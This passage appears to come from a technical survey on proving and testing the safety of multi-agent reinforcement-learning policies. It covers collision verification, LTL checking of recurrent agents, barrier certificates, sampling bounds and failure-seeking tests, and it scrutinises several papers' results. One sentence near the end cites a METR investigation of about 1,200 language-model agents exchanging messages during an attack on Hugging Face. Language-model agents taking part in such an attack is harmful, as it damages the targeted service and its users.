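Dong and colleagues trained two networks on a million examples to imitate Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles, a hand-written collision-avoidance algorithm. The match was close, with a mean squared error of 0.001. The analysis allowed for sensor errors of up to 0.5, the radius of an agent, in each coordinate.

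ReBAR took about 11 seconds and did not find the pair safe. The danger was greatest when agent 2 was below and to the right of agent 1, which makes sense because agent 2's goal was above and to the left of agent 1's, so their paths crossed. In simulations, some of the flagged positions led to a collision at the next step.

According to the paper's abstract, this pair shows that the method can verify collision avoidance. But the only pair the paper reports as safe everywhere is the one with a stationary agent.

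The polygon is still useful as an alarm when the proof fails. While the agents are moving, a check that takes about 1.4 milliseconds determines whether their current positions, allowing for sensor error, could lie inside the polygon. If they could not, no collision is possible at the next step. Dong and colleagues also extended the analysis to five steps before a collision, which gives earlier warnings. But each of these polygons builds on the previous one, so false alarms can accumulate. Unlike a shield, the alarm doesn't provide a safe alternative action.

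#### Up to ten agents

For larger teams, ReBAR-MA applies the same analysis to every pair of agents. If every pair passes, the whole team is safe. There are no risks to add up across pairs, because passing means that a collision between the two agents is impossible.

Checking pairs is sound here because each network receives the states of the whole team, and the solver lets the other agents be anywhere in the region. The result for one pair therefore holds whatever the rest of the team does. Farooq and Iqbal, by contrast, had to estimate the behaviour of neighbouring drones from simulated runs. The disadvantage of letting the other agents be anywhere is that a pair may fail because of an arrangement that never occurs.

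Dong and colleagues measured the running time for teams of two to ten agents, whose networks each had two hidden layers of 20 units. Checking each pair took 201 to 322 seconds, and the time increased only modestly for larger teams. A team of ten has 45 pairs, so checking them one after another would take about four hours, while checking them all in parallel would take five or six minutes.

These agents were not trained to avoid each other, and the analysis found unsafe positions, as expected. The experiment shows that the computation is feasible for ten agents with small networks, but it doesn't include a ten-agent team that was proved safe. ReBAR-MA has not yet proved the safety of any team in which several agents move and avoid each other.

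### Agents with memory

ReBAR's networks have no memory, and the only property it verifies is collision avoidance. A separate line of work covers networks with memory and a wider range of properties.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) describes how this work developed. In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues verified single agents with recurrent networks by copying the network for every time step. This worked only for a fixed number of steps, and the verification problem grew quickly with each step. A 2020 method by Akintunde and colleagues covered several agents, but only agents without memory. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio found a more compact way to write the constraints for a recurrent network and a way to prove some safety properties for unlimited time. The 2025 framework handles several agents with memory and any LTL formula.

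The environment model includes the possible next states but not their probabilities, so this framework cannot express a 1% limit on the probability of a collision. The environment and the networks must also be piecewise linear. Hosseini and colleagues therefore replaced the curved dynamics of their test environments with piecewise-linear approximations. A proof about an approximation applies to the original only if the model also allows for the approximation error.

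#### A fixed number of steps

To check a property over a limited number of steps, the verifier encodes the whole run as one set of constraints. The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier can always determine whether the property holds, but doing so may take exponential time.

The framework first tries a faster method that tracks only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. The paper illustrates its weakness with a small recurrent network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1. Its output is

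$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. Both depend on the same inputs, and the first is never larger than the second, so the output is always 0. The mixed-integer solver finds this because its constraints track the shared inputs. The fast method treats the terms as if they varied independently, which would let $z$ rise by 1 at each step and reach 3 after three steps, so it cannot prove that $z$ stays at or below 2.

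The bounds from the fast method are useful even when they don't prove the property on their own. In this example, they show that $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the second ReLU unit is always active and the solver no longer needs a yes-or-no variable for it.

Hosseini and colleagues compared three generations of the method on a single simulated moon lander with two recurrent layers of 32 units. Over five steps, the 2019 method took more than two hours, the 2023 encoding about 80 seconds, and the new method about 50 seconds. The 2019 method could not finish six steps within the 10,000-second limit. Over ten steps, the new method took between 396 and 553 seconds, about four times faster than the 2023 encoding, although the paper describes the gain over longer runs as around an order of magnitude.

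#### Unlimited time

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every LTL property of these systems when time is unlimited. They use three partial methods, each of which can settle some questions:

- **Bounded search** examines every run up to some number of steps. It can refute "the agents never collide" by finding a collision, or prove "the agent eventually lands" if every run lands within the limit.
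- **A lasso** is a run that returns to an earlier state, including the contents of every agent's memory, without the desired event having happened. The run can then repeat the loop forever, which refutes "eventually".
- **An inductive invariant** is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system stays safe forever.

The table shows what each method can establish. Even where it says "yes", the method may return "unknown".

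| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

ReBAR's proof also uses an invariant, the set of all joint states where the agents are apart. The framework of Hosseini and colleagues searches for an invariant instead of fixing one in advance. One search starts from the initial states and adds every state reachable from them until no new ones appear. The other starts from all possible states and applies one step at a time until every state that remains possible is safe.

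The lasso algorithm, as printed, can report loops that don't exist. It collects the states that are possible at each step and reports a loop if the sets for two different steps overlap. Suppose a counter starts somewhere between 0 and 10 and rises by one at each step. It always reaches 100, but its possible values at steps 0 and 1 overlap, so the algorithm would wrongly report that it may never get there. The solver also has to require that a single run visits the same state twice, as the paper's definition of a lasso does.

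The experiments on behavior over unlimited time all involve single agents. In one of them, the agent balances a pole on a cart. For a policy with 32 recurrent units, the paper reports a proof, completed in 41 seconds, that the pole's angle always stays within the tightest of four limits. Yet the tool timed out on two of the looser limits, which is puzzling because a proof of the tightest limit also proves the looser ones. These results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

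#### Two and four agents

In their multi-agent test, Hosseini and colleagues checked teams of two and four agents on a task in which the agents spread out over landmarks. Each agent's network had two recurrent layers of eight units, and the agents could start anywhere within a square. The checks covered time limits of up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

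Both properties concerned only the first agent. The first formula requires it to reach a landmark and stay there, and the second requires it to keep coming back to one. According to the paper, the first holds and the second fails. This is impossible, even with the time limits, because any run that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second. The paper may have swapped the two formulas' labels, in which case the agent keeps returning to a landmark but doesn't stay.

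Neither formula covers collisions, although avoiding them is part of the task. The framework could express collision avoidance, but the paper doesn't show how long checking it would take.

### Building only the states that the policies reach

Dong and Hosseini and their colleagues put the networks' equations into the solver, so each extra unit in a network can make the problem harder. Gross avoids this by using a finite-state model and using the networks only to look up actions.

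His agents take turns, and the state includes a variable for whose turn it is. The tool reads this variable to decide which network to query, and otherwise builds the chain as it does for a single agent. An agent that has dropped out of the game can only pass the turn on. The agents must observe the full state and cannot have memory, but their networks can be fairly large; most had two layers of 256 units.

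The whole Pokémon endgame had about 517 million transitions, while the chain for the trained policies had 40,315. On that chain, the tool took 401 seconds to find that agent 1 uses its last healing potion with probability 0.65.

A check of the whole game, for example with PRISM-games, covers every policy the agents might have, so its guarantees still hold after retraining. The smaller chain covers only one set of networks, so the tool has to rebuild it if an operator retrains any of them.

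The most informative test of interaction involved three agents that collect coins on a 4 by 4 grid. They can attack each other, and the game ends if two of them collide. The positions of the agents and the coin, together with whose turn it is, have

$$16^3 \times 16 \times 3 = 196{,}608$$

combinations, even without counting the agents' health. The trained policies reached only about 200 states. In 47 seconds, the tool found that they collide with probability 0.36. Gross trained these agents only to measure the tool's performance, so the high figure doesn't reflect badly on the method.

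The result for 100 agents, in the game with a safer and a riskier gamble, is modest. The finished chain has as many transitions as states, so each state has exactly one successor. There is therefore only one possible run, and a single simulation would have given the same result. Each agent's choice also seems to affect only its own health, so the agents hardly interact.

The approach can also work when agents act simultaneously instead of taking turns, because a tool can query all the networks in each state and combine their actions. But Gross's tool replaces random policies with their most probable actions, so its results are exact only for deterministic policies.

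### Learned certificates for large teams

A barrier function is a way to describe an inductive invariant with a single number. It assigns a value $h(s)$ to every state $s$ and must meet three conditions:

1. $h(s) \ge 0$ in every starting state.
2. $h(s) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
3. If $h(s) \ge 0$, the agents' next actions lead only to states where $h$ is still at least 0.

A system that meets all three conditions never reaches an unsafe state. Take the car that drives towards a cliff and can reduce its speed by one before each move. If $f$ is the number of free cells ahead and $v$ is the speed, a suitable function is

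$$h(f, v) = f - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The fraction is the car's stopping distance. With two free cells and a speed of 3, $h = 2 - 3 = -1$, so the car has started braking too late. With three free cells, $h = 0$. The car slows to 2 and moves two cells, which leaves one free cell and keeps $h$ at 0. It then slows to 1, moves into the last free cell, and stops.

Nobody knows such a formula for most teams, so researchers train a neural network to represent $h$, often together with the agents' policies. Each agent applies the function to itself and its neighbours, so the calculation for one agent depends on how many neighbours it has rather than the size of the team. Learned certificates therefore work in much larger teams than the solver-based methods.

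Such a certificate proves safety only if its conditions are shown to hold everywhere. Training usually penalises violations at sampled states, which encourages the network to meet the conditions but does not prove that it always does. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (2021), Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained policies with eight agents and ran them with up to 1,024. They learned the certificate from samples and supported it with a statistical argument about unseen states. *GCBF+* (2024), which was also run with up to 1,024 agents, uses graph neural networks because they can handle a varying number of neighbours. It shows that one graph-based barrier function can keep a team of any size safe if the conditions hold. However, its network was also trained on samples, without a proof that it meets the conditions in every state.

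The overview table in Garg and colleagues reflects this difference. It lists shields as guaranteeing safety in both theory and practice, but learned certificates only in theory, because the assumptions behind the theory may not hold for the trained network.

Rare violations matter more in larger teams. Suppose the third condition fails in one of every ten million situations an agent may face. Checking a million random situations would then miss the problem about 90% of the time. But a thousand agents running for a thousand steps also face a million situations. If these resemble the random ones, about one run in ten includes a violation. After a violation, the guarantee no longer applies, though a collision may not follow.

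Verifiers can prove the conditions for some learned certificates, and Marzari and colleagues cite recent work that does so. They warn, however, that this approach shifts the burden of verification to the certificate, which is itself a neural network.

For a team, the verifier might only need to check one agent and its neighbours. If it proved the third condition for up to five neighbours, covering everything they are allowed to do, the result would hold for a team of any size as long as no agent ever had more than five neighbours. This would not work for every property. Garg and colleagues point out that staying in radio contact is a property of the whole team, because a link can safely break only if messages can take another route.

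The largest team in the exact checks had 100 agents that hardly interacted. By contrast, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, described about 1,200 language-model agents exchanging messages during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

| Method | Agents tested | Dynamics assumed | Property checked | Guarantee |
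|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAR and ReBAR-MA | 2 for safety, up to 10 for running time | Known and linear, with bounded sensor error | No collision, at the next step or ever | Sound, but may answer "unknown"; the only pair found safe had one stationary agent |
| LTL verification with memory | 2 and 4 | Piecewise linear, without probabilities | One agent's visits to landmarks, with time limits of up to 9 steps | Exact for the piecewise-linear model when there is a time limit |
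| Turn-based model checking | 2 or 3 that interact, up to 100 that hardly do | Finite model with known probabilities | PCTL formulas, such as the probability of a collision | Exact for deterministic policies, up to numerical error |
| Learned barrier functions | Up to 1,024 | Known, may be nonlinear | No collision | Holds only if the certificate meets its conditions, which training checked on samples |

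## What can sampling and testing establish when proof is out of reach?

When Gross ran a model checker on a whole game without fixing any policies, the checker ran out of memory at 24 agents. Simulation avoids this problem because each run only has to keep the current joint state in memory. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy is also the same for 24 agents as for two.

### Why the number of states drops out

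Suppose an engineer runs a team with frozen policies $N$ times, independently, and records $X_i = 1$ if run $i$ ends in a collision and $X_i = 0$ if not. Let $p$ be the true collision probability and $\hat p$ the fraction of runs that end in a collision. How likely is $\hat p$ to exceed $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more?

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean $m$ reaches a value $c$ with probability at most $m/c$. Applying it to $e^{t\sum_i (X_i - p)}$, for any $t > 0$, gives

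$$\Pr(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-tN\varepsilon}\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,[e^{t(X-p)}]\big)^N \;\le\; e^{-tN\varepsilon + Nt^2/8}.$$

The second step only uses the fact that $X$ lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The same argument works for a $\hat p$ that is too low, so the chance of an error in either direction is at most twice as large. This is Hoeffding's bound:

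$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep that chance below $\delta$, the engineer needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states or agents, because each run contributes only a 0 or a 1. An estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, whether the team has 12 joint states or $10^{20}$. Larger teams make each run slower, but only in proportion to their size. For example, ten robots that act for 200 steps need 2,000 network queries per run.

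The guarantee also depends on the statistical method. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound if its 95% interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, they found that many simulation tools give wrong answers more often than their stated confidence levels allow.

The standard textbook confidence interval fails if a hundred simulations of the ten meetings at the junction show no collision. Its width depends on the spread of the results, which is zero here, so the tool would report with "95% confidence" that the collision probability is exactly 0. For the same data, Hoeffding's bound gives an upper limit of 13.6%, which is correct but loose. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend, uses the exact binomial distribution and gives an upper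 limit of 3.6%.

Budde and colleagues also warn against adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough. Its width depends on the results so far, so this rule tends to stop sampling when those results are misleading.

Sampling works best for properties with a time limit, because every simulated run has to end. Robots A and B are certain to collide eventually, but about 37% of runs stopped after 1,000 meetings contain no collision.

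### Rare failures and changed teams

If a team fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, this chance must be at most 1% when $p = 0.0001$, so

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 46{,}050.$$

All 46,050 runs have to succeed. A limit of one in a million requires about 4.6 million successful runs. Hoeffding's bound requires about 265 million runs to estimate a probability to within 1 in 10,000, because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare.

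Many safe teams would not pass this test. A team that fails once in 20,000 runs fails at half the allowed rate, but it has only a 10% chance of completing 46,050 runs without a failure. A team that fails once in a million runs has about a 95% chance.

Sampling also works poorly for results close to a limit. The true collision probability at the junction, which the model checker computes from 12 states, is 0.000045 below the 1% limit. Estimating it to within that margin at 95% confidence takes about 916 million runs by Hoeffding's bound, and well over ten million with a tighter method.

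The runs also test only one joint policy, so the engineer has to repeat them if an operator retrains robot B. If each of ten robots can run either of two software versions, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible teams, and testing each team with 46,050 runs takes about 47 million runs in total. Sampling avoids the exponential growth in states, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with the number of robots if the guarantee has to cover every combination of policies.

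### Sampling an agent's memories

Simulating whole runs gives little information about situations that the runs seldom reach. A designer may want to know how an agent would act in a particular situation, whatever history led to it. For an agent with a recurrent network, this means checking its action for every memory vector it could have at that point.

Calculating the exact share of bad memories is hard even for one agent. Deciding whether a neural network has any unsafe input is NP-complete. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) that counting all the unsafe inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions exist rather than whether one exists. The proof turns a logical formula into a network with exactly one unsafe input for each way of making the formula true, so counting the unsafe inputs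 also counts the formula's solutions.

One exact algorithm keeps splitting the set of inputs in half until every piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On a toy network it counted 8,951 unsafe inputs out of 10,201, but it becomes impractical for even moderately large networks. The same difficulty applies to recurrent networks, because one step of a recurrent network is an ordinary network if the observation is fixed and the memory vector is treated as the input.

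*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Marzari and Marchesini (2026), therefore estimates the share by sampling. Their method, RNN-ProVe, has four steps:

1. While the agent trains, record pairs of environment states and the memory vectors the agent had in them.
2. Use these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a given memory can occur in a given state.
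3. Choose a state to check, draw random vectors from the whole range of the memory, and keep those the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each accepted memory, together with the observation for that state, and calculate the fraction that lead to an undesired action.

The total error allowance $\varepsilon$ has three parts:

$$\varepsilon = \hat e + \varepsilon_{\text{clf}} + \varepsilon_{\text{ver}}.$$

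Here $\hat e$ is the classifier's error rate on held-out data, $\varepsilon_{\text{clf}}$ allows for the limited size of that data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ver}}$ allows for the limited number of accepted memories. Hoeffding's bound gives the sample size needed for each of the two $\varepsilon$ terms.

In the paper's example, the total error is 5% and the confidence is 99.9%. The classifier is wrong 1% of the time, which leaves 2% for each of the other parts, and each may fail with probability 0.0005. The required sample size is therefore

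$$\frac{\ln(2/0.0005)}{2 \times 0.02^2} = \frac{\ln 4000}{0.0008} \approx 10{,}368.$$

The paper prints $\ln(2000)$, which would give about 9,501, but it reports 10,362. That is close to the correct figure, so the printed logarithm looks like a typo.

Marzari and Marchesini tested single agents that avoid obstacles on a grid and pairs of agents that must push a heavy box together. In the box task, a violation means an agent in front of the box doesn't push. The table shows averages over ten trained policies, with a million sampled vectors and 99% confidence.

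| Task | Exact method | RNN-ProVe | Stated error margin | Sampling without the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 4 by 4 grid | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% | ±1.00 points | 23.87% |
| One agent, 8 by 8 grid | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% | ±1.05 points | 21.24% |
| One agent, 16 by 16 grid | no result in 45 minutes | 0.79% | ±2.61 points | 4.94% |
| Two agents, 10 by 10 grid | not applicable | 1.18% | ±1.76 points | – |
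| Two agents, 20 by 20 grid | not applicable | 1.73% | ±2.12 points | – |

RNN-ProVe took 18 to 48 milliseconds for each of these estimates. That can't include training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the data. The classifier matters because, as the last column shows, most of the memories sampled without it could never occur, and the policy often acts badly on them.

For both pairs of agents, the error margin is larger than the estimate. On the smaller grid, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.94%, so the result doesn't show whether it is within a 1% limit. More samples would shrink the margin only so far, because they don't reduce the classifiers' error rate, $\hat e$. On the larger grid, one agent's classifier was wrong 0.77% of the time, which accounts for over a third of the margin.

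### Does the error margin hold?

Hoeffding's bound on the classifier's error applies only to memories drawn in the same way as the held-out data. Marzari and Marchesini collected data during training and held out a fifth of it for testing. RNN-ProVe then uses the classifier on random vectors from the whole range of the memory, most of which never arise from a real history. A classifier that is 99.98% accurate on the held-out data can be much less accurate on these vectors. The proof assumes the two error rates are the same, so it doesn't establish the stated margin.

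Even an accurate error rate for the random vectors could understate the error in the estimated violation rate. On the smallest grid, the classifier accepted about 13% of the vectors. If it wrongly accepted 1% of all the vectors, those mistakes would make up nearly 8% of the accepted ones, and that estimate could be off by up to 8 points instead of 1.

The results on the smallest grid are reassuring, though. That grid was small enough to work out exactly which memories can occur, and the exact method gave 1.44% with this true set and 1.43% with the learned classifier. On the 8 by 8 grid, the exact method relied on the same learned classifier as RNN-ProVe, so their close agreement doesn't test the classifier. The box task had no exact result for comparison.

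RNN-ProVe's percentages measure shares of the volume of possible memories, regardless of how often those memories occur. A group of memories that fills 1% of the volume might arise in half of all real runs or in one in a million, so a violation rate of 1.18% is not the probability that something goes wrong during a run.

The figure for a team is the failure rate of its worst agent, following the agent-by-agent definition of safety discussed earlier. But the box moves only if both agents push. If the worst agent fails to push with probability 1.73%, the chance that at least one agent fails is between 1.73% and 3.46%, depending on how often they fail together. A designer who needs an upper limit for the whole team can add the agents' failure rates, including their error margins.

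### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures, so search-based testing looks for them deliberately. One common method, a genetic algorithm, begins with random starting positions, keeps those where the agents do worst, and combines and alters them to produce the next round of tests.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a filter designed for teams, called DisQ. It compares the reward estimates of agents trained by Q-learning. Agents that share a reward should roughly agree on how much the team can expect from a given state. If one expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one of them is wrong. DisQ takes each agent's estimate for its best action, $Q_i^{\max}$, and adds up the differences between all pairs:

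$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(s) - Q_j^{\max}(s) \right|.$$

The tester first measures $D$ at 25 random starting states and sets a threshold that about 90% of starting states should fall below. The tester then runs the team only from starting states above the threshold. Rejecting a state takes one query per agent and no simulation.

The experiments used four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent gives directions and the other moves. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. The agents in a team either shared one network or each had their own.

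The table gives the percentage of executed runs that failed. A run counted as a failure if its reward was among roughly the lowest 5% in random testing, so random testing has a failure rate of about 5% by design. The rate is higher in some rows because many runs had the same reward.

| Environment (agents) | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
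| Speaker Listener (2) | shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Speaker Listener (2) | separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread (2) | shared | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Simple Spread (2) | separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3) | shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread (3) | separate | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Coin Collector (2) | shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
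| Coin Collector (2) | separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improves both random and genetic testing in most cases. The failure rates support this for random testing, where they rose in 12 of the 16 configurations, including the larger Simple Spread teams. But for genetic testing, they rose in 8 configurations and fell in the other 8.

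In every configuration, search methods also found fewer failures in total with DisQ than without it, because DisQ skipped most of the candidates. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, genetic search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 runs without DisQ and 1,008 in 4,444 runs with it. DisQ is therefore most useful when each run takes a lot of time or compute.

### When agreement is misleading

DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward. In between 63% and 85% of the failures there, disagreement never rose above the threshold. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, disagreement was a better sign of failure, but it often came too late for DisQ. Only 22% of failures showed it at the start, so DisQ would have skipped the other 78%, including the 60% that showed it only later in the run.

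The DisQ filter also depends on good value estimates. For a partly trained shared network, random testing with DisQ found failures at a rate of 2.7%, about half the rate of random testing alone. DisQ's advantage shrinks as more of the reward depends on each agent's own performance, and nearly disappears when that share exceeds 90%. DisQ doesn't work for PPO policies, which output action probabilities instead of value estimates, or for another company's robots if the tester can't see inside their networks.

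Defining failure as a low reward can also miss safety violations. In Simple Spread with two separate networks, the agents collided in 47.6% of the failed runs and 21.7% of the others. Since only about 5% of runs failed, roughly nine in ten runs with a collision counted as passes, so a tester who cares about collisions should define failure as a collision.

A high failure count may also come from one mistake repeated many times, and Gross and colleagues say they can't tell how varied their failures are. Other testers look for variety directly. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) search for failures that are likely and differ from each other. Testing single agents, they found up to 83% more unique failures than an earlier tool in a driving task and 40% more in a parking task. *DreamTest* (2026), which also tests single agents, groups runs by behaviour and counts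 the groups that contain failures. For teams, *FairTest* (2026) describes an existing tool, MASTest, that alters agents' actions at critical moments and favours tests in which individual agents or the whole team behave in new ways.

### Why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence

A single simulated collision refutes "the robots never collide" for the simulated system, however the tester found it. But the calculation behind the 46,050 runs assumes that the runs are independent and start from the same mix of situations as the real team. When a tester searches for failures by choosing the starting situations, 46,050 runs without a failure don't establish that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. All the failures may lie in situations the search didn't cover, such as states where the agents agree and are all wrong.

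For the same reason, a high failure rate in a search doesn't mean the team often fails in normal use. When the agents in Speaker Listener had separate networks, 22.7% of the runs chosen by genetic search with DisQ failed, compared with 5% of random runs of the same agents.

An engineer can search for faults and use random runs to estimate how often the team fails. Retraining the agents to fix a fault creates a new joint policy, so the random runs have to come after the last repair.
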